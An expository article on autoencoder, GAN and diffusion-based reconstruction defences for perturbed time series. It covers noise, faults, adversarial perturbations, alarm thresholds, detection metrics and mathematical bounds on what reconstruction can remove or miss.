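# Reconstructing perturbed time series: autoencoder and GAN-based defences

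## Perturbed series, reconstruction and reconstruction error

A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered in time, such as the hourly load on a power grid, the pressure in a pump or the electrical trace of a heartbeat. Forecasting programs predict the next values of a series, classifiers sort it into categories, and monitoring systems use it to decide whether a machine needs attention. All of them can fail when the series they receive differs from the one the process produced. Reconstruction-based defences put a neural network in front of such a system. Engineers train this network to reproduce clean, undisturbed series. They can then treat a poor reproduction of an incoming series as a warning, or give the system the network's output instead of the incoming series.

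Most of these methods come from anomaly detection, the search for readings that depart from a series' normal pattern. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (Coulaud, Akbarinia and Masseglia, 2026) lists two alternatives to reconstruction in that field: methods that compare each stretch of data with the others, and methods that forecast the next value and measure the error.

### Windows and what disturbs them

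A reconstruction model works on one window at a time. A window is a fixed number of consecutive readings, say 100, and if the series has several channels, for instance one per sensor, it holds 100 readings from each. Windows can overlap. In *Lightweight Multi-Scale Anomaly Detection for Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, Wani and Sarangi (2026) start a new window at every time step, so a series of 1,000 readings yields 901 windows of length 100, compared with 10 if the windows didn't overlap.

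A perturbation is any change to a clean series. If $x$ is the clean window and $\delta$ is the perturbation, the model receives only their sum, $\tilde{x} = x + \delta$. Most of the difficulty of the subject arises because nobody downstream sees $x$ or $\delta$ separately.

Random noise is untargeted and changes every reading slightly. It may come from the sensor's electronics or from rounding. Even so, *Generative Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Cao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) counts it among the main obstacles to finding anomalies, because it blurs the normal pattern and makes real departures from it harder to detect.

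Faults and gaps are usually larger and more local. A loose contact may produce a single implausible spike, and a failed component may shift a channel for hours. Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection*, separate point anomalies, whose immediate neighbours are normal, from segment anomalies, which cover an interval. They also describe values that lie within the usual range but do not fit their surroundings, such as a midday load at three in the morning. Missing readings and uneven sampling also belong in this category. Most networks need a value at every time step, so gaps have to be filled, and filling one with a zero or the last known value perturbs the series.

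An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker computes to make a particular model give a wrong output. Tariq, Le and Woo (2022), in *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, consider an attacker who has compromised a sensor or the link that carries its data. They rescale the data to mean zero and standard deviation one, and let the attacker move each reading by at most 0.1. Random noise of that size would hardly matter, but an attacker can coordinate the changes so that their effects add up. Suppose a model adds up 100 readings. Random shifts of plus or minus 0.1 largely cancel and typically move the total by about 1, whereas an attacker who gives all the shifts the same sign moves it by 10.

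Contamination occurs earlier, when training data that the engineers assumed to be clean includes perturbed or anomalous series. It can be accidental, as when nobody notices a failing sensor in the archive, or deliberate. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), uses the term data poisoning for attacks in which an adversary inserts or modifies training samples. In either case, the model may learn to reconstruct disturbances that it should fail to reconstruct.

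### Autoencoders and GANs

An autoencoder consists of two networks in a row. The encoder compresses the window $x$ into a much shorter vector, the latent code $z = \mathrm{enc}(x)$, and the decoder expands the code back into a full window, $\hat{x} = \mathrm{dec}(z)$. For a single-channel window of length $w$, Wani and Sarangi give the usual training loss, the mean squared difference between input and output:

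$$L(x,\hat{x}) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{t=1}^{w}(x_t-\hat{x}_t)^2$$

Training adjusts the weights of both networks to lower the average loss over the clean training windows. It needs no labels because the input is also the target output. If 100 readings have to pass through, say, 8 numbers, the network has to rely on what the training windows have in common, such as a daily cycle, because it cannot store each reading separately. The model's learned range is the set of all windows it can output after training. A denoising autoencoder has the same parts, but it receives a corrupted window $\tilde{x}$, and its loss compares the output with the clean original $x$. Training it requires pairs of corrupted and clean windows, which engineers can make by adding artificial noise to clean ones.

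In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, two networks train against each other. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), introduced the design and compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. The generator $G$ turns a vector of random numbers $z$ into an artificial sample. The discriminator $D$ receives real and artificial samples and outputs the probability that a sample is real. Both networks train on one quantity:

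$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The first average is over real samples and the second is over random codes. Training adjusts $D$ to raise the total by classifying samples more accurately, and adjusts $G$ to lower it by producing samples that $D$ classifies as real. In the ideal end state, the artificial samples have the same distribution as the real ones and $D$ outputs ½ everywhere. Training can fall short of this in practice, and Goodfellow and colleagues warn of a collapse in which $G$ maps many different codes to the same output. In a defence, the learned range would then be too narrow and would exclude some normal windows.

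A plain GAN also lacks a mapping from windows to codes, which a defence needs to reconstruct the window it receives. One can search for the code whose output is closest to that window, or train another network to predict the code, an extension suggested in the original GAN paper. Some designs avoid the problem by using an autoencoder as the generator, so that the discriminator evaluates reconstructions. Cao and colleagues describe models of this kind and diffusion models, which learn to turn pure noise into a series by gradually removing the noise.

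### Reconstruction error and the threshold

Let $R$ stand for the whole reconstruction model, whatever its type, so that $\hat{x} = R(\tilde{x})$. For a window with $C$ channels, the reconstruction error at time step $t$ is

$$e_t = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}(\tilde{x}_{t,c}-\hat{x}_{t,c})^2$$

and the error of the whole window is the average over its time steps:

$$\bar{e} = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{t=1}^{w} e_t$$

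*WinoTS* (2026), a paper on pretraining models for time series, scores single time steps, while *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026), which works with simulated jet engines, scores windows. The choice matters for short faults because a spike with an error of 10 at one time step adds only 0.1 to the average of a 100-step window. When windows overlap, each reading has several reconstructions, and Coulaud and colleagues average its errors over all the windows that contain it. In their tests on single-channel series, every model detected anomalies better this way than with disjoint windows, with average relative gains of up to 28 per cent.

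An error means little until one knows how large errors are on clean data, because even a good model leaves some residue. A common recipe runs the model over clean windows, takes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their errors, and puts the threshold at

$$\tau = \mu + \lambda\sigma$$

A window triggers an alarm if its error exceeds $\tau$. The jet-engine paper computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from healthy training data alone and gives $\lambda = 2.5$ as an example. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) uses $\lambda = 5$, with a separate threshold for each context in which a vessel moves. A higher $\lambda$ produces fewer false alarms but more misses.

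The expected number of false alarms is less certain than the formula suggests. If the errors followed a normal distribution, as the maritime paper assumes they roughly do, about 6 clean windows in 1,000 would lie more than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and about 3 in 10 million more than 5. But the errors are averages of squares, which cannot fall below zero and often have a long upper tail. Without an assumption about the distribution's shape, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that at most about 14 per cent of clean windows lie more than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and at most about 4 per cent more than 5.

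Some other ways of setting the threshold do not rely on clean data. *Unified Taxonomy for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) cites studies that use the largest error on the training or validation data, so a single unusual window can distort the threshold. Validation data are the safer basis, since a network usually reproduces its own training windows better than new ones. The same survey describes searching many candidate thresholds for the one that agrees best with the labels of the true anomalies, but an operator facing a new disturbance has no such labels. *WinoTS* follows the protocol of a public code library, TSLib, which pools the errors from training data and unlabelled test data and flags a preset top percentage, so the perturbed test windows affect the threshold applied to them.

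### Flagging and repair

Flagging means raising an alarm when the reconstruction error exceeds the threshold. Repair, or purification, means passing $\hat{x}$ to the next model in place of $\tilde{x}$. The same network can serve for both, but the two uses have different requirements.

A perturbed window $\tilde{x}$ can be flagged if its reconstruction $R(\tilde{x})$ lies further from $\tilde{x}$ than is usual for clean windows, wherever exactly $R(\tilde{x})$ lies. Repair requires $R(\tilde{x})$ to be close to the clean window $x$. The reconstruction error does not measure that distance, and $x$ is not available when the repair is made.

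A model that merely copied its input would be useless for both detection and repair, because its error would be zero on every window and every perturbation would remain in its output. Coulaud and colleagues point out that a linear model could in theory converge to such a copy, though this does not happen in practice under standard training. Partial copying is a more realistic concern. According to Zhong and colleagues, standard autoencoders often reconstruct anomalous inputs too. Wani and Sarangi observe that small or brief deviations are often smoothed out or absorbed into the reconstruction, so the score barely changes. For repair, smoothing out a deviation is the desired result, whereas absorbing it leaves the perturbation in the output.

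A six-point example makes this concrete. Suppose that every clean window of some process has the shape (0, 1, 2, 2, 1, 0), a rise and a fall, times a height that varies from window to window, plus a little noise. A minimal autoencoder then needs only one number as its latent code, the height that fits the received window best by least squares:

$$z = \frac{\tilde{x}_2 + 2\tilde{x}_3 + 2\tilde{x}_4 + \tilde{x}_5}{10}$$

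The decoder multiplies the shape by $z$, so the learned range is all multiples of that shape. Suppose a noise-free window has a true height of 3, but its third reading arrives as 11 instead of 6. The code then becomes (3 + 22 + 12 + 3)/10 = 4 instead of 3.

| Time step | Clean value (unseen) | Received | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
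| 3 | 6 | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The window's error is 15/6 = 2.5. If clean windows have a mean error of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the threshold at $\lambda = 2.5$ is 0.9, so the window raises an alarm. The largest single error is at the perturbed reading. The repair changes that reading from 11 to 8, which is closer to the true 6 but still wrong, because the perturbed value has raised the estimated height. For the same reason, the repair makes three correct readings wrong. It still helps overall, since the sum of squared distances from the clean window falls from 25 to 10.

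If the third reading is off by only 1, the window's error is 0.1, which is too low to raise an alarm, but the repair still removes 60 per cent of the squared disturbance. If a calibration fault instead multiplies the whole window by 4/3, the model receives (0, 4, 8, 8, 4, 0), which lies in its learned range, and returns it unchanged. The error is then zero, so there is no alarm and the repair removes none of the disturbance.

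Detection and repair also differ, whatever the network, because an unusual reading may be correct. Wani and Sarangi illustrate their method with a slight break in the daily rhythm of New York taxi passenger numbers, and suggest that such a dip might reflect a local event. If so, flagging the dip is useful, but repairing it would replace a correct measurement with a false one in the forecaster's input. A good detection score on such data is therefore weak evidence that a method is suitable for repair.

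### Two meanings of "adversarial", and kinds of attack

In the paper that introduced GANs, Goodfellow and colleagues warned readers about the word "adversarial". In "generative adversarial network" it refers to a training method in which two networks compete. In "adversarial perturbation" and "adversarial example" it refers to an input that someone has computed to mislead a trained model. A reconstruction model with GAN-style training may never have been exposed to adversarial perturbations, so its name is not evidence that it resists them. "Adversarial training" on its own usually means a different defence, which NIST describes as adding adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data.

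The fast gradient sign method is a simple way to compute such an input. It uses the gradient of the model's loss, which shows for each reading whether a small increase would make the model's output better or worse. In the notation of Tariq and colleagues, for an input series $s$ with correct output $y$, the perturbation is

$$\eta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_s L(s,y))$$

Every reading moves by the same small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction increases the loss. Projected gradient descent takes several such steps and pulls the result back inside the permitted limit after each one. An attacker may want an anomaly detector to raise an alarm on normal data or to miss a real anomaly.

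The gradient depends on the model's weights, which the attacker knows in a white-box attack. NIST uses this term for full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. The attacker can still train a surrogate model, compute the perturbation on it and send the result to the real target, since adversarial examples often carry over from one model to another. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the system.

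Attacks on a defended system differ in whether they take the defence into account. Suppose the reconstruction model $R$ processes the input before it reaches the forecaster $f$. An attacker who ignores the defence looks for a $\delta$ within the permitted size that makes $L(f(x+\delta), y)$ large. An adaptive attacker instead maximises $L(f(R(x+\delta)), y)$ under the same size limit. If the system also raises alarms, the adaptive attacker must keep the reconstruction error of $x+\delta$ below the threshold $\tau$. An experiment that gives the attacker every weight of $f$ therefore does not test an adaptive attack if the attack is computed without $R$.

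Many other defences, mostly for image classifiers, have failed against stronger attacks than those used to test them. NIST describes one evaluation that bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that circumvented 13 published defences. Researchers had often tested such defences against relatively weak attackers. Testing a defence only with attacks designed for the forecaster alone does not show that it can withstand attacks that also target the defence.

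### Scoring a detector

The ordinary measures of flagging start from three counts, which Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, define for single readings or for whole segments. True positives (TP) are anomalies that the detector flags, false positives (FP) are normal data that it flags, and false negatives (FN) are anomalies that it misses. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, recall is the share of anomalies that the detector finds, and F1 combines them in a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low:

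$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \quad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \quad F_1 = \frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Suppose a series has 1,000 readings, 20 of them anomalous, and a detector flags 25, of which 15 are true anomalies. Its precision is 0.60, its recall 0.75 and its F1 about 0.67. Its accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is 98.5 per cent, but a detector that never raised an alarm would reach 98 per cent.

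F1 depends on both the error and the chosen threshold, whereas the area under the curve (AUC) covers all possible thresholds. The most familiar version, AUC-ROC, is the area under a plot of the share of anomalies found against the share of normal readings wrongly flagged. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous reading has a higher error than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. When anomalies are rare, AUC-ROC can make a detector look better than it is. Flagging 5 per cent of the normal readings looks harmless on this curve, but in the example it means 49 false alarms for 20 anomalies. AUC-PR, the area under a plot of precision against recall, makes this problem visible, and guessing scores only about the share of anomalies in the data, here 0.02. Coulaud and colleagues use AUC-PR as their main measure. They also report F1 without point adjustment, a rule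 they regard as biased, which counts a whole anomalous segment as found if the detector flags any one point in it.

Repair needs different measures from these. To test a repair, an experimenter needs both the clean and the perturbed series, and can get them by adding a known perturbation to clean data. The experimenter can then measure either the distance between the output and the clean original, or the change in the next model's error when it receives the repaired series.

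## Mathematical results on what reconstruction can remove

In the six-point example, the minimal autoencoder removed 60 per cent of the squared disturbance when one reading was wrong, and none when a calibration fault scaled the whole window. Both figures depend on how the perturbation lies relative to the learned range. If that range is flat, a short calculation gives the fraction removed for any perturbation. For curved ranges and realistic networks, most known results are averages and upper bounds.

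### Projection onto a subspace

A window of $w$ readings is a point in $w$-dimensional space, with one coordinate per reading. If every clean window is a weighted sum of $d$ fixed patterns, the clean windows lie in a $d$-dimensional subspace, the equivalent of a line or plane through the origin. Orthogonal projection, written $P$, maps a received window to the nearest point of this subspace. Clean windows already lie there, so $Px = x$, and for a perturbed window

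$$P\tilde{x} = P(x+\delta) = x + P\delta$$

The projection deletes the part of $\delta$ at right angles to the subspace and keeps the part inside it.

Suppose $\delta$ is white noise, meaning that its readings are uncorrelated, with mean zero and the same variance $\sigma^2$. Its energy, the sum of its squared readings, has an expected value of $w\sigma^2$. Now rotate the coordinate axes so that the first $d$ of them span the subspace. White noise has the same variance in every direction, so each new coordinate still has variance $\sigma^2$. The projection keeps $d$ coordinates and sets the other $w-d$ to zero, which gives

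$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\|P\delta\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|\delta\|^2} = \frac{d\sigma^2}{w\sigma^2} = \frac{d}{w}$$

With 100 readings and $d = 5$, 5 per cent of the expected noise energy remains. Individual windows vary around this figure. If the noise is Gaussian, about one in 20 keeps more than 11 per cent.

The ratio $d/w$ is an average over all directions, and a particular perturbation can keep a much larger or smaller share of its energy. In the six-point example, reconstruction removes five sixths of the expected energy of white noise. It removes an error in the first reading completely, because the pattern is zero there, and leaves the calibration fault unchanged, because the fault lies inside the subspace.

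A smaller $d$ removes more noise, provided that $d$ patterns are enough to describe the clean windows. If they are not, the projection also deletes the part of the clean window outside the subspace, and the expected squared error of the repair becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\|P\tilde{x}-x\|^2 = \|x-Px\|^2 + d\sigma^2$$

Without repair, the error would be $w\sigma^2$. For $w = 100$ and $d = 5$, repair therefore increases the error once the deleted part of the clean window has more than 95 per cent of the noise's expected energy. If the sensor has little noise, this can be a small amount of real detail. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an autoencoder with too little capacity can lose such detail, since it may keep the directions that all groups of normal data share and discard those specific to one group.

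*Rate-Optimal Denoising with Deep Neural Networks* (Heckel, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proved a similar result for autoencoders with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is linear within each of many regions of its input space, so its outputs lie in a collection of $d$-dimensional subspaces. If the input is Gaussian noise, the output very probably keeps at most about $d/w$ of the noise's energy, times a factor that grows with the logarithm of the layer widths.

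The theorem is of limited use for short time series. It requires $32\,d\log(2N) \le w$, where $N$ is the product of the decoder's layer widths, including the output width $w$. No window of 100 readings meets this condition, even with a one-number code, and a five-number code needs more than 1,250 readings. The theorem also covers only inputs that are pure noise. A nonlinear network's response to $x+\delta$ is not the sum of its responses to $x$ and $\delta$, so the result only suggests what happens to a noisy series. However, in Heckel and colleagues' experiments on images, trained generators did reduce noise to a level proportional to the code length.

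They also studied the latent-code search that a plain GAN needs to reconstruct a window. This search can get stuck at a local optimum. A modified gradient descent provably avoids this and achieves the $d/w$ rate up to similar factors, but the proof assumes random generator weights and layers that widen rapidly towards the output.

### The optimum of the denoising loss

The loss of a denoising autoencoder is the average of $\|R(\tilde{x})-x\|^2$ over its training pairs. Consider one received window $\tilde{x}$. Many clean windows could have produced it, and their average, weighted by how probable each one is, is the conditional mean $m(\tilde{x}) = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \tilde{x}]$. For any output $R(\tilde{x})$, the expected loss splits into two parts:

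$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|R(\tilde{x})-x\|^2 \,\big|\, \tilde{x}\big] = \|R(\tilde{x})-m(\tilde{x})\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[\|x-m(\tilde{x})\|^2 \,\big|\, \tilde{x}\big]$$

The cross term is zero because $x - m(\tilde{x})$ averages to zero. The network does not affect the last term, so the loss is lowest when $R(\tilde{x}) = m(\tilde{x})$. The argument holds for any kind of corruption, including missing readings, but it assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent $m$.

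For Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each reading, the conditional mean has a simple form. Let $p_\sigma$ be the probability density of the noisy windows. Then

$$m(\tilde{x}) = \tilde{x} + \sigma^2 \nabla \log p_\sigma(\tilde{x})$$

Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2020), in *Solving Linear Inverse Problems Using the Prior Implicit in a Denoiser*, credit the result to a 1961 paper by Miyasawa and give a short proof. The noisy density is the clean density $p$ blurred by the Gaussian density $g$ of the noise, $p_\sigma(\tilde{x}) = \int g(\tilde{x}-x)\,p(x)\,dx$. Differentiating $g$ produces a factor $(x-\tilde{x})/\sigma^2$, so

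$$\sigma^2 \nabla p_\sigma(\tilde{x}) = \int (x-\tilde{x})\, g(\tilde{x}-x)\, p(x)\, dx$$

Dividing both sides by $p_\sigma(\tilde{x})$ turns the left side into $\sigma^2\nabla\log p_\sigma(\tilde{x})$. The right side becomes the average of $x-\tilde{x}$ over the clean windows $x$ that could have produced $\tilde{x}$, which is $m(\tilde{x})-\tilde{x}$.

The gradient of the log density, also called the score, points in the direction in which the density of noisy windows, $p_\sigma$, increases fastest. The ideal denoiser corrects each window with a single step in that direction. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, showed that when the noise is very small, the density of the clean windows can replace $p_\sigma$. If the clean windows lie only on a thin surface, they have no such density. *Landing with the Score* (2025) explains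 that the ideal output then approaches the window's projection onto that surface as the noise shrinks.

A single reading is enough to show the cost of this correction. Let the clean value $x$ be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 4, and let the noise have variance 1. The received value then has variance 5, its log density is $-\tilde{x}^2/10$ plus a constant, and the gradient is $-\tilde{x}/5$. The formula gives

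$$m(\tilde{x}) = \tilde{x} - \tfrac{1}{5}\tilde{x} = 0.8\,\tilde{x}$$

*Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator* (Efron, 2023) gives the general factor $A/(A+1)$ for a signal variance $A$ and a noise variance of 1. When $A = 4$, the factor is 0.8, and the error after repair is $0.8\delta - 0.2x$, where $x$ is the clean value and $\delta$ is the noise. The expected squared error for a given $x$ is $0.64 + 0.04x^2$. Since $x^2$ averages 4, the overall expected squared error is 0.8, compared with 1 without repair.

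This improvement is an average over all clean values. The repair still multiplies an unperturbed value of 3 by 0.8, changing it to 2.4.

| Clean value | Noisy input, no repair | Noisy input, repaired | Undisturbed input, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 1 | 2.08 | 1.44 |

The table gives expected squared errors. Even when noise is present, the repair increases the squared error on average for clean values above 3 or below −3, which are about 13 per cent of all values. These are the peaks and troughs, which often matter most to a forecaster. Efron describes this kind of shrinkage as a deliberate bias that improves a group of estimates as a whole.

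Repairing every reading lowers the average squared error only if more than 44 per cent of readings are noisy, because the repair lowers the expected squared error of a noisy reading by 0.2 and raises that of an undisturbed one by 0.16. Training on a realistic mixture of the two reduces the damage to undisturbed readings, but also the benefit to noisy ones. If one reading in ten is noisy, the best fixed multiplier is about 0.976, which turns an undisturbed 3 into 2.93 and lowers the average squared error by only about 2 per cent.

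Whole windows behave in much the same way. Pretorius, Kroon and Kamper (2018), in *Learning Dynamics of Linear Denoising Autoencoders*, analysed networks without nonlinear units, which treat each principal direction of the training data separately. A principal direction is a pattern of variation that is uncorrelated with the others. If the data have variance $\lambda$ along such a direction, the trained network multiplies that component of the window by

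$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\sigma^2}$$

With a noise variance of 1, a daily cycle with variance 99 keeps 99 per cent of its height, while a faint pattern with variance 0.25 keeps 20 per cent. Projection is the extreme case, in which each pattern is either kept in full or removed entirely. A real but rare pattern, such as the response to an unusual operating condition, contributes little variance to the training data, so the network can remove most of it along with the noise.

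The ideal denoiser also depends on the noise level in training. The multiplier 0.8 is best for a noise variance of 1, but it increases the expected error if the actual variance is below 0.44. Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli report that image denoisers without additive constants in their layers can adapt to noise levels absent from their training data. This helps when the noise level differs from training, but the Gaussian formula offers no guarantee for other kinds of error, such as those from a drifting sensor or an attacker.

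### How much a perturbation can change the reconstruction error

An attacker can choose the worst perturbation, so averages over random noise are of little help. Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2020) studied autoencoders under such attacks in *Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact*. Their analysis includes a worst-case bound for models that map each input to the nearest point of the learned range. The bound uses the distance $\rho(u) = \|u-R(u)\|$ as the reconstruction error. For a single-channel window, $\rho^2/w$ is the mean squared error from the previous section.

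Let $u$ be a window before the perturbation and $v$ the same window after it, with $\|v-u\| \le e$. Then

$$\rho(v) \le \|v-R(u)\| \le \|v-u\| + \|u-R(u)\| \le e + \rho(u)$$

The first inequality holds because $R(v)$ is the point of the learned range nearest to $v$, so $R(u)$, another point of that range, cannot be nearer. The next one is the triangle inequality. Exchanging $u$ and $v$ gives $\rho(u) \le e + \rho(v)$, and together the two results give

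$$|\rho(v)-\rho(u)| \le e$$

In the experiments of Tariq and colleagues, the attacker can change each reading by up to 0.1. In a single-channel window of 100 readings, this allows a perturbation of size $\sqrt{100 \times 0.1^2} = 1$. If the alarm threshold is a distance of 3 (a mean squared error of 0.09), an anomalous window at a distance of 4.5 can fall no lower than 3.5, so it still raises an alarm. An anomalous window at 3.8 might fall to 2.8 and escape detection, and a normal window at 2.5 might rise to 3.5 and cause a false alarm. The guarantee protects only decisions about windows that are more than 1 away from the threshold.

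It also applies only to flagging, because the reconstruction itself can jump even though the error changes gradually. Suppose all clean windows are sine waves of the same height that can start at any point of the cycle. They form a circle in the space of windows, with a flat line at its centre, equally far from every wave. A tiny perturbation of a nearly flat window can change its nearest wave to the opposite one, with peaks in place of troughs, while the reconstruction error hardly changes. This cannot happen if the learned range is a subspace, because projection onto a subspace never moves two windows further apart.

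Ordinary autoencoders do not meet the condition of the bound exactly. In *Is an encoder within reach?*, Hauschultz, Palm and colleagues describe the encoder as an approximation to nearest-point projection, and note that the nearest point need not be unique. For an autoencoder trained on photographs of faces, they could guarantee uniqueness for almost none of the validation images. Adjusting the latent code after encoding, as Goodge and colleagues do in their Approximate Projection Autoencoder, can bring the result closer to true projection. If this search always ends within $\eta$ of the smallest possible distance, the same proof gives a bound of $e+\eta$, but $\eta$ is unknown if the search gets stuck.

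Without any projection, a weaker bound follows from the model's Lipschitz constant $L$. This is the smallest number for which

$$\|R(u)-R(v)\| \le L\,\|u-v\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. In other words, $L$ is the largest factor by which the model can stretch the distance between two windows. Going from $v$ to $R(v)$ by way of $u$ and $R(u)$ gives

$$\rho(v) \le \|v-u\| + \|u-R(u)\| + \|R(u)-R(v)\| \le \rho(u) + (1+L)e$$

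Exchanging $u$ and $v$ again shows that the error changes by at most $(1+L)e$. In the numerical example, the anomaly with an error of 4.5 is guaranteed to stay above the threshold of 3 only if $L$ is below 0.5. A useful autoencoder cannot have such a small $L$ because it must reproduce different clean windows accurately, which requires an $L$ of about 1 or more. With $L = 5$, the bound allows a change of 6, so the anomaly's error could in principle fall to zero.

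Deep networks can have a large $L$ because the stretch factors of their layers multiply. Ten layers that each stretch distances by up to 1.5 can together stretch them by up to 58, although the true figure may be much lower. Ordinary training does little to prevent this, since the loss depends only on outputs for the training windows. Denoising helps somewhat. Alain and Bengio showed that training with a small amount of noise is nearly equivalent to adding a penalty of $\sigma^2$ times the squared size of the model's derivative. But this penalty is averaged over the training data, so it may not reduce $L$ much, which depends on the steepest point anywhere.

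Even an ideal denoiser's output can change sharply with small changes in its input. If a clean value is either −1 or 1 with equal probability and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the ideal denoiser returns the conditional mean, $\tanh(100\,\tilde{x})$. Received values of 0.01 and −0.01 become 0.76 and −0.76. The slope at zero is 100, so $L = 100$. Random noise almost never moves a value from −1 or 1 to near zero, so the steep region has practically no effect on the training loss. An attacker who can make larger changes may be able to reach that region.

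### Diffusion purification

Faults and adversarial perturbations are not Gaussian noise, so a denoiser trained on Gaussian noise may treat them as part of the signal. Diffusion purification adds Gaussian noise to mask the perturbation, then removes the noise. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) developed this method for images as DiffPure. It needs a diffusion model trained on clean data, but it needs no examples of attacks and leaves the classifier unchanged.

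The forward step mixes the received window with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of variance 1:

$$x_{\alpha} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\tilde{x} + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$$

The window is unchanged at $\alpha = 1$ and only noise remains at $\alpha = 0$. The defence stops adding noise at a chosen $\alpha$ between these values. The reverse process then removes the noise in many small steps. At each step, the network estimates the gradient of the log density at the current noise level. This gradient also appears in the formula for the ideal denoiser. DiffPure also adds a little new noise at each step, so two runs on the same input give different outputs.

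Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and perturbed inputs move steadily closer as the forward process adds noise. *LoRID* (2024) contains the same result for a discrete-time process and gives the signal-to-noise ratio at the stopping point as $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. If two windows are a distance $D$ apart, their noisy versions are centred $D\sqrt{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$ standard deviations apart, which determines how well any test can distinguish them. The following table shows how often the best possible test would correctly identify which of two known windows the noise was added to, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

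| $\alpha$ | Clean window and its perturbed copy, distance 1 | Two clean windows, distance 2 | Two clean windows, distance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 93% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 84% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 63% | 95% |

Moving 100 readings by 0.1 each produces a distance of 1. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the noise hides much of the perturbation and preserves large differences between clean windows, but begins to blur smaller ones. At $\alpha = 0.1$, it removes almost all of the perturbation and much of the fine detail. No choice of $\alpha$ can hide a perturbation and preserve a real difference of the same size. The reverse process fills in the lost detail based on what was common in its training data.

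Nie and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the distance between the purified output and the clean original. The bound equals the size of the perturbation when the defence adds no noise, and it rises as the noise increases. It therefore reflects the distortion that purification can add but not how much of the perturbation it removes, so it cannot identify the best noise level. Nie and colleagues expect that level to be fairly low in most cases because adversarial perturbations are usually small.

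Too much noise can also produce a realistic output that is wrong. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) call this purification error in *NADD* and illustrate it with data grouped around −1 and 1. If the clean value is 1 and the reverse process adds no randomness, then by symmetry the result ends up near −1 whenever the forward noise pushes the value below zero. This happens in about 2 per cent of cases when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and in 16 per cent when it is 1. Their method uses more noise than earlier ones, and a correction during the reverse process keeps the output within a set range of distances from the original.

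The randomness of DiffPure's reverse process also reduces its accuracy. A perfect version would draw one clean series at random from those that could underlie the noisy one, with the correct probabilities, instead of returning their average, the conditional mean. The expected squared error of such a draw is twice that of the conditional mean. In the earlier example with signal variance 4 and noise variance 1, starting the reverse process directly from the noisy reading would give an error of 1.6, compared with 0.8 for the conditional mean and 1 for no repair. Averaging ten independent runs would lower the error to 0.88 but require ten times as much computation.

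## Mathematical results on what reconstruction error misses

In the six-point example, a calibration fault that scaled the whole window produced no reconstruction error. Much larger faults can go undetected in the same way. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that linear models reconstruct some points perfectly, no matter how far they are from the training data. It also reports that nonlinear autoencoders can fail in this way.

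### Perfect reconstruction far from the training data

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the $d$ directions in which the training windows vary most and rebuilds each window from its components along them. Suppose the training windows have mean zero, and let the columns of the matrix $V$ be these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, so that $V^\top V = I$. The model is then

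$$R(u) = VV^\top u$$

which is orthogonal projection onto a subspace. Now choose any code $c$ of $d$ numbers and form the window $a = Vc$. Its reconstruction is

$$R(a) = VV^\top V c = Vc = a$$

so its error is zero, whatever the length of $c$. If a training window $x_i$ has the code $c_i = V^\top x_i$, Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\|a-x_i\|^2 = \|x_i-Vc_i\|^2 + \|c-c_i\|^2 \ge \|c-c_i\|^2$$

If $c$ is longer than the longest training code by $\Delta$, then $a$ is at least $\Delta$ away from every training window, and $\Delta$ can be arbitrarily large.

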